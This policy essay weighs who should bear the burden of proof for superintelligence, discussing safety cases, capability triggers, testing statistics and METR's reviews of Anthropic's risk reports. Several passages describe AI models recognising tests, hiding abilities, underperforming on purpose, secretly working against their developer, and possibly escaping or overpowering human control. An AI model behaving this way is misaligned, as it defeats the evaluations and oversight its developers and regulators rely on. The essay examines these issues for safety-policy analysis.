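Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who would restrict AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they start from the liberal democratic principle that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that stops companies from releasing open models, which anyone can download and run, takes something from people who would have benefited, and it owes them a better justification than a forecaster's guess. If someone defended a restrictive policy by saying that the risk was *low*, Narayanan and Kapoor would want the same scrutiny of that estimate. They ask for less justification when less is at stake, so a government can prepare for economic disruption without first satisfying every reasonable doubter.

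But the same principle can count against building superintelligence. Many reasonable people reject the belief that it would be safe, and a company that acts on that belief exposes them to a risk of death without asking. And if the decisive evidence would come only with the disaster, those who want restrictions can't prove their case in time, however great the danger is. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a state would have no limits if it could ban anything that somebody imagines ending the world. That is a fair worry, though it is unusual for people who make a technology to warn that it may kill everyone.

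In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wrote that developers of the most advanced AI should have to show that their plans keep the risk within acceptable limits, as makers of aircraft and medical devices do. Developers impose the risk on everyone else. They also hold most of the evidence, so a rule that makes outsiders prove the danger rewards a company for withholding its test results.

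One problem with this rule is that nobody can yet tell an AI company what would prove a superintelligence safe, whereas a drug company knows before it starts which trials would satisfy the regulator. A burden of proof that no evidence could meet is effectively a ban. People who want a ban may not mind, but they should then argue for it openly and address the harm it would do, including the deaths that Bostrom expects a well-behaved superintelligence to prevent. A national rule would also leave developers in other countries free to carry on.

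Narayanan and Kapoor avoid the problem by choosing policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. A reader asked in the comments whether such policies shouldn't also do some good if the risk is high.

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, set out the pair's view that AI is a technology like electricity or the internet, not something like a separate species. They have since restated their position with a colleague in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). The three call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They criticise people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, among whom they count many AI chief executives and some of the industry's strongest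 critics. They also criticise people who treat today's institutions as fixed. They say slowing down can provide valuable time, but preserving the status quo should not become a goal in itself.

They don't discuss the burden of proof there, but their main recommendation makes it matter less. They want to make society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. A government can justify much of this without winning the argument about superintelligence, since a hospital with good backups is safer whether the attacker is a rogue AI or a person. However, resilience helps only against disasters that leave people able to recover. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about how a superintelligence would fight, backups would save nobody, so a government that relied on resilience alone would be assuming they are wrong.

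Kapoor and colleagues also want early warning of AI that can automate AI research. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents had written, and the team plans to repeat the tests with better models. They also ask whether drug trials, which take years, could become faster and more efficient. This example suggests how a government might lighten an AI developer's burden of proof without removing it.

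### Asking for evidence, or asking for time

The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and dozens of governments support, calls the problem of when to act the "evidence dilemma". The February 2026 edition explains that AI changes quickly, while evidence about its risks and what reduces them comes slowly. A government that acts on thin evidence may adopt a useless or harmful policy, but waiting for strong evidence may leave people unprotected.

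Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that people can demand evidence to delay regulation. They compare the AI debate with those over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when industries called for better evidence to make regulation seem less urgent. But they also argue that the first aim of AI regulation should be to obtain more evidence, and they list 15 things regulators could do to get it.

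The comparison with tobacco shows that a call for evidence can be a tactic, but it can't show that the danger from superintelligence is real. In 1965 researchers could already count lung cancers among smokers, and no comparable data exist for superintelligence. Someone who sincerely asks for evidence should be able to say what would change their mind and should support efforts to find it. A company doesn't meet this standard if it opposes restrictions because the evidence is weak and also opposes rules that would make it publish its test results.

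Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science*, that scientific understanding should inform policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence. Governments could encourage companies to test models before release, require them to disclose more about their safety practices, watch for harm afterwards and protect outside researchers who look for flaws. Casper and colleagues could support most of this. The two groups differ mainly in emphasis, and both still face the harder question of what a government should do while the evidence is still coming in. A disclosure rule is far less burdensome than a ban, so a government needs much weaker evidence to justify it.

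Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks people have moved on to checking claims too soon. She writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies' safety claims are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. There is no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to escape human control. She wants investigators to work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk, finding creative ways to test them and publishing as much of the evidence as they can. Outsiders would then have to trust that an evaluator such as METR isn't lying, but they wouldn't have to trust its judgement.

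### Four candidates for a standard

If a government places the burden of proof on developers, it has to tell them what would count as proof. People have proposed several answers.

| Standard | What would satisfy it | Could a developer meet it before building superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| Broad scientific consensus | Nearly all the relevant experts agree that the plan is safe | Perhaps, if they come to share a well-tested theory |
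| Numerical limit | Evidence that the chance of disaster is below a set figure | Not by testing alone |
| Capability trigger | A measurement showing whether a model has a named ability | Yes, if the test is accurate and the warning comes early |
| Safety case | An argument that has good evidence at each step and survives attack | For some weaker systems; nobody knows how for superintelligence |

The Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Its signatories, who include Hinton and Bengio, call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The statement doesn't define how broad the consensus must be or who counts as a scientist.

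Suppose a regulator required nine experts in ten to put the chance of extinction at 1% or less. In the 2022 tournament, half of the AI experts said 3% or more and a quarter said 12% or more, so a panel of them would have failed the requirement. Three-quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less, close to the required share. Both groups were forecasting extinction by AI before 2100, not judging a particular design. The regulator's choice of panel could therefore strongly influence the outcome.

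Physicists came close to a consensus that the Large Hadron Collider was safe before CERN switched it on, because they shared theories that had passed many tests. AI researchers could in principle do the same. But until they have such a theory, a vote among them would mostly measure what they already believed, and an AI company could shift the result by hiring people who agree with the company.

### Three million trials

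Regulators require, roughly, that a failure that would destroy a large airliner happen less than once in a billion flight hours. A regulator could set a similar numerical limit for AI, and a developer might hope to meet it by testing.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a system fails in a share *p* of trials and each trial is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, testers set that chance at 5%:

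(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Testers who see no failures in *n* trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*, because a higher rate would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. To show that a system fails less than once in a million trials, they need three million trials without a failure. If they see one failure, they need about 4.7 million in all. To show through flight testing alone that it meets the airliner limit, an aircraft would have to fly for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a disaster.

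Engineers estimate failure rates too low to measure directly by combining test results with knowledge of how an aircraft works. Suppose an airliner has three separate hydraulic systems, and tests show that each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in a given hour. If the failures are independent, the chance of all three failing in the same hour is one in a billion. But failures are not always independent. In 1989 a burst engine disabled all three hydraulic systems of a DC-10. AI developers who use one model to watch another face the same difficulty, because two models with similar training may share a fault. Barrett and colleagues note that going from everyday reliability to aviation's level takes a massive increase in rigour and evidence.

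A low failure rate per use can still add up to a high risk. With a failure rate of one in a million and a million independent uses, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. To be 95% confident that the total risk over *N* uses is below 1%, testers have to show that the rate is below 0.01/*N*, which takes 300 × *N* trials without a failure. An AI that people use a billion times a day would need about 110 trillion such trials to cover a single year.

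The number of trials is much smaller for an AI that needs only one chance to take over the world. Setting *N* at 1 gives 300, which a laboratory could run in an afternoon. However, the 3/*n* rule assumes that a failure is as likely in a trial as in real use. To meet that assumption, each trial would have to give the AI a real opportunity to take over the world, which nobody can safely do.

Trials on weaker systems can't settle whether a superintelligence would be safe, because a system too weak to overpower humans has little reason to try, and a stronger one may recognise that it is in a simulation. If an AI recognises 99% of its trials as tests and always behaves well in those, three million clean trials include only 30,000 that reveal anything about how it behaves elsewhere. Testers can then put an upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour of one in 10,000, rather than one in a million. If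 it recognises every trial, they can't set a limit.

This problem already affects current models. The International AI Safety Report's 2026 edition warns that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, METR (2026) said its main disagreement with the company was that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results of the alignment assessment.

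The trials are also less independent than they look, because all three million are runs of the same model. If training has left that model with a disposition to seize power when it safely can, every run shares that disposition, and the runs will tend to reveal it or miss it together.

### A promise that depends on a measurement

With a capability trigger, a company promises that if a test shows a model has a certain ability, such as automating AI research, it will add safeguards or stop. Until then it can carry on as before. Afterwards it has to show that going further is safe, so the burden of proof moves from the company's critics to the company at a point both know in advance. Testers can measure an ability to do research more easily than a hidden intention, provided the model isn't deliberately underperforming.

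People can disagree about whether a model has reached a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the models Anthropic had on July 15. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August document METR reviewed, lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the recent changes to the company's policy.

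A company can also change what it promised to do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint by AI safety campaigner Nathan Calvin that the third version of this policy abandoned Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risk. Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

He has a point, because a company can't know years ahead which measurements will matter. But a company that can move the threshold, judge whether a model has crossed it and change what happens next may never bear the burden of proof. A regulator or an outside evaluator would have to control at least one of those decisions.

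### METR's review of a low-risk finding

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For an AI, it can rest on the claim that the system is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would not try. A superintelligence would not be too weak and would probably be good at getting around safeguards, so a safety case for one would have to rest mostly on the claim that it would not try to cause a catastrophe.

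Anthropic's August report contains something close to a safety case for its own models. It concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from their misalignment was low as of July 2026, a risk Anthropic had previously called "very low". Eight claims support this conclusion. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they have hidden. Another is that a model is very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment across all of its behaviour. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that something would prevent a catastrophe.

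On October 20, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They relied much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training.

Invented figures show why the basis for the claim matters. Suppose there is a 3% chance that a model is severely misaligned without anyone knowing, a 40% chance that safeguards would then fail, and a 1% chance that the model would then be capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The risk is 0.03 × 0.4 × 0.01, or 0.012%. If a later model has a 50% chance of being capable enough and nothing else changes, the risk is 0.6%, which is fifty times as high. METR's agreement therefore applies to the models of July 2026 and gives little support to a similar claim about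 later models.

Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. A finding of low risk is weak evidence if the methods would probably have produced it even if the risk were high. Suppose the methods produce a finding of low risk 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.4, so someone who was 80% sure that the risk was low before reading the report should be 84% sure afterwards.

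Anthropic acknowledges some of the same gaps. Its list of limitations says that the models may have stronger hidden abilities and recognise tests more often than it believes, and that dangerous abilities or tendencies may appear suddenly as models grow. The reviewers also read an internal version of the report, and examples that Anthropic withheld from the public led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

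So METR accepted the report's conclusion without accepting that the report had proved it. These positions are consistent, because a best guess can be right even when the evidence for it would not meet a demanding standard. METR's review would therefore have supported a regulator who required only a best guess and let Anthropic continue, and also one who required the company to rule out misalignment and did not let it continue.

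Even this check had limits. The reviewers worked only from the report, and they describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text, though it removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators much more access but then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. It said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR says much of this evidence could reasonably be interpreted in more than one way. Outsiders can't check which interpretation is better, so they have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty, which is what Cotra hoped to avoid. Anthropic's concern has some basis, since publishing ways to build AI faster could increase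 the risk that the evaluators were trying to measure.

### Showing what the decision-maker understands

Even a good safety case has to persuade the decision-maker, and Barrett and colleagues think that person's understanding should be tested separately. In the past, they say, a good safety case was enough to show that its writers understood the system. That is less certain now, because companies are rushing to release models and AI can write documents that look coherent without anyone understanding them. A minister might approve a long, orderly argument that neither she nor the people named as its writers could defend.

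Their proposal involves two documents. One, the Understanding Basis, explains why the available understanding is good enough. It has to show that the argument is coherent, that evidence supports it, and that its simplifications are true enough for the decision. They applied the same checks to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. The Understanding Basis also has to compare the argument with outside sources and explain any conflict.

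The other is a Personal Understanding Statement, in which the decision-maker claims to understand enough to decide and supports that claim. It covers four subjects: the argument for safety, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and the reasons for framing the decision that way. For each, she has to show that she can explain it, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. An examiner might ask the minister what would happen if the monitoring failed for a day, or which test result would make her withdraw her approval. She can rely on experts for some of this if she can justify it. She also has to list what she does not understand and say whether it matters.

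Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an imaginary company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants an AI agent to write some of its code, but the agent might secretly work against the company. They could draw on a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for this kind of risk. As they worked through the questions, they changed both the plan and its documentation. They withdrew an inherited assurance about human oversight. They also had to consider how long the company would take to respond after detecting a problem, and what it would do about code already in robots it had sold.

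The trial was an exercise on paper. Barrett and colleagues devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding, but nobody has yet taken them. Companies like RobotCorp would also need safety cases for the AI models they buy, but the leading developers don't currently supply such cases.

Understanding a system doesn't make it safe. A minister could pass every test and correctly conclude that nobody knows what the system will do. Barrett and colleagues regard that as a useful result, because if we can't understand very advanced AI, that is worth knowing. For RobotCorp, a gap in the list might concern one type of coding error, and an engineer could explain why it doesn't matter. For a superintelligence, the list would probably include whether it would keep behaving well once it could overpower everyone. To approve it, the minister would have to sign a statement that she either knows the answer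 or can do without it.
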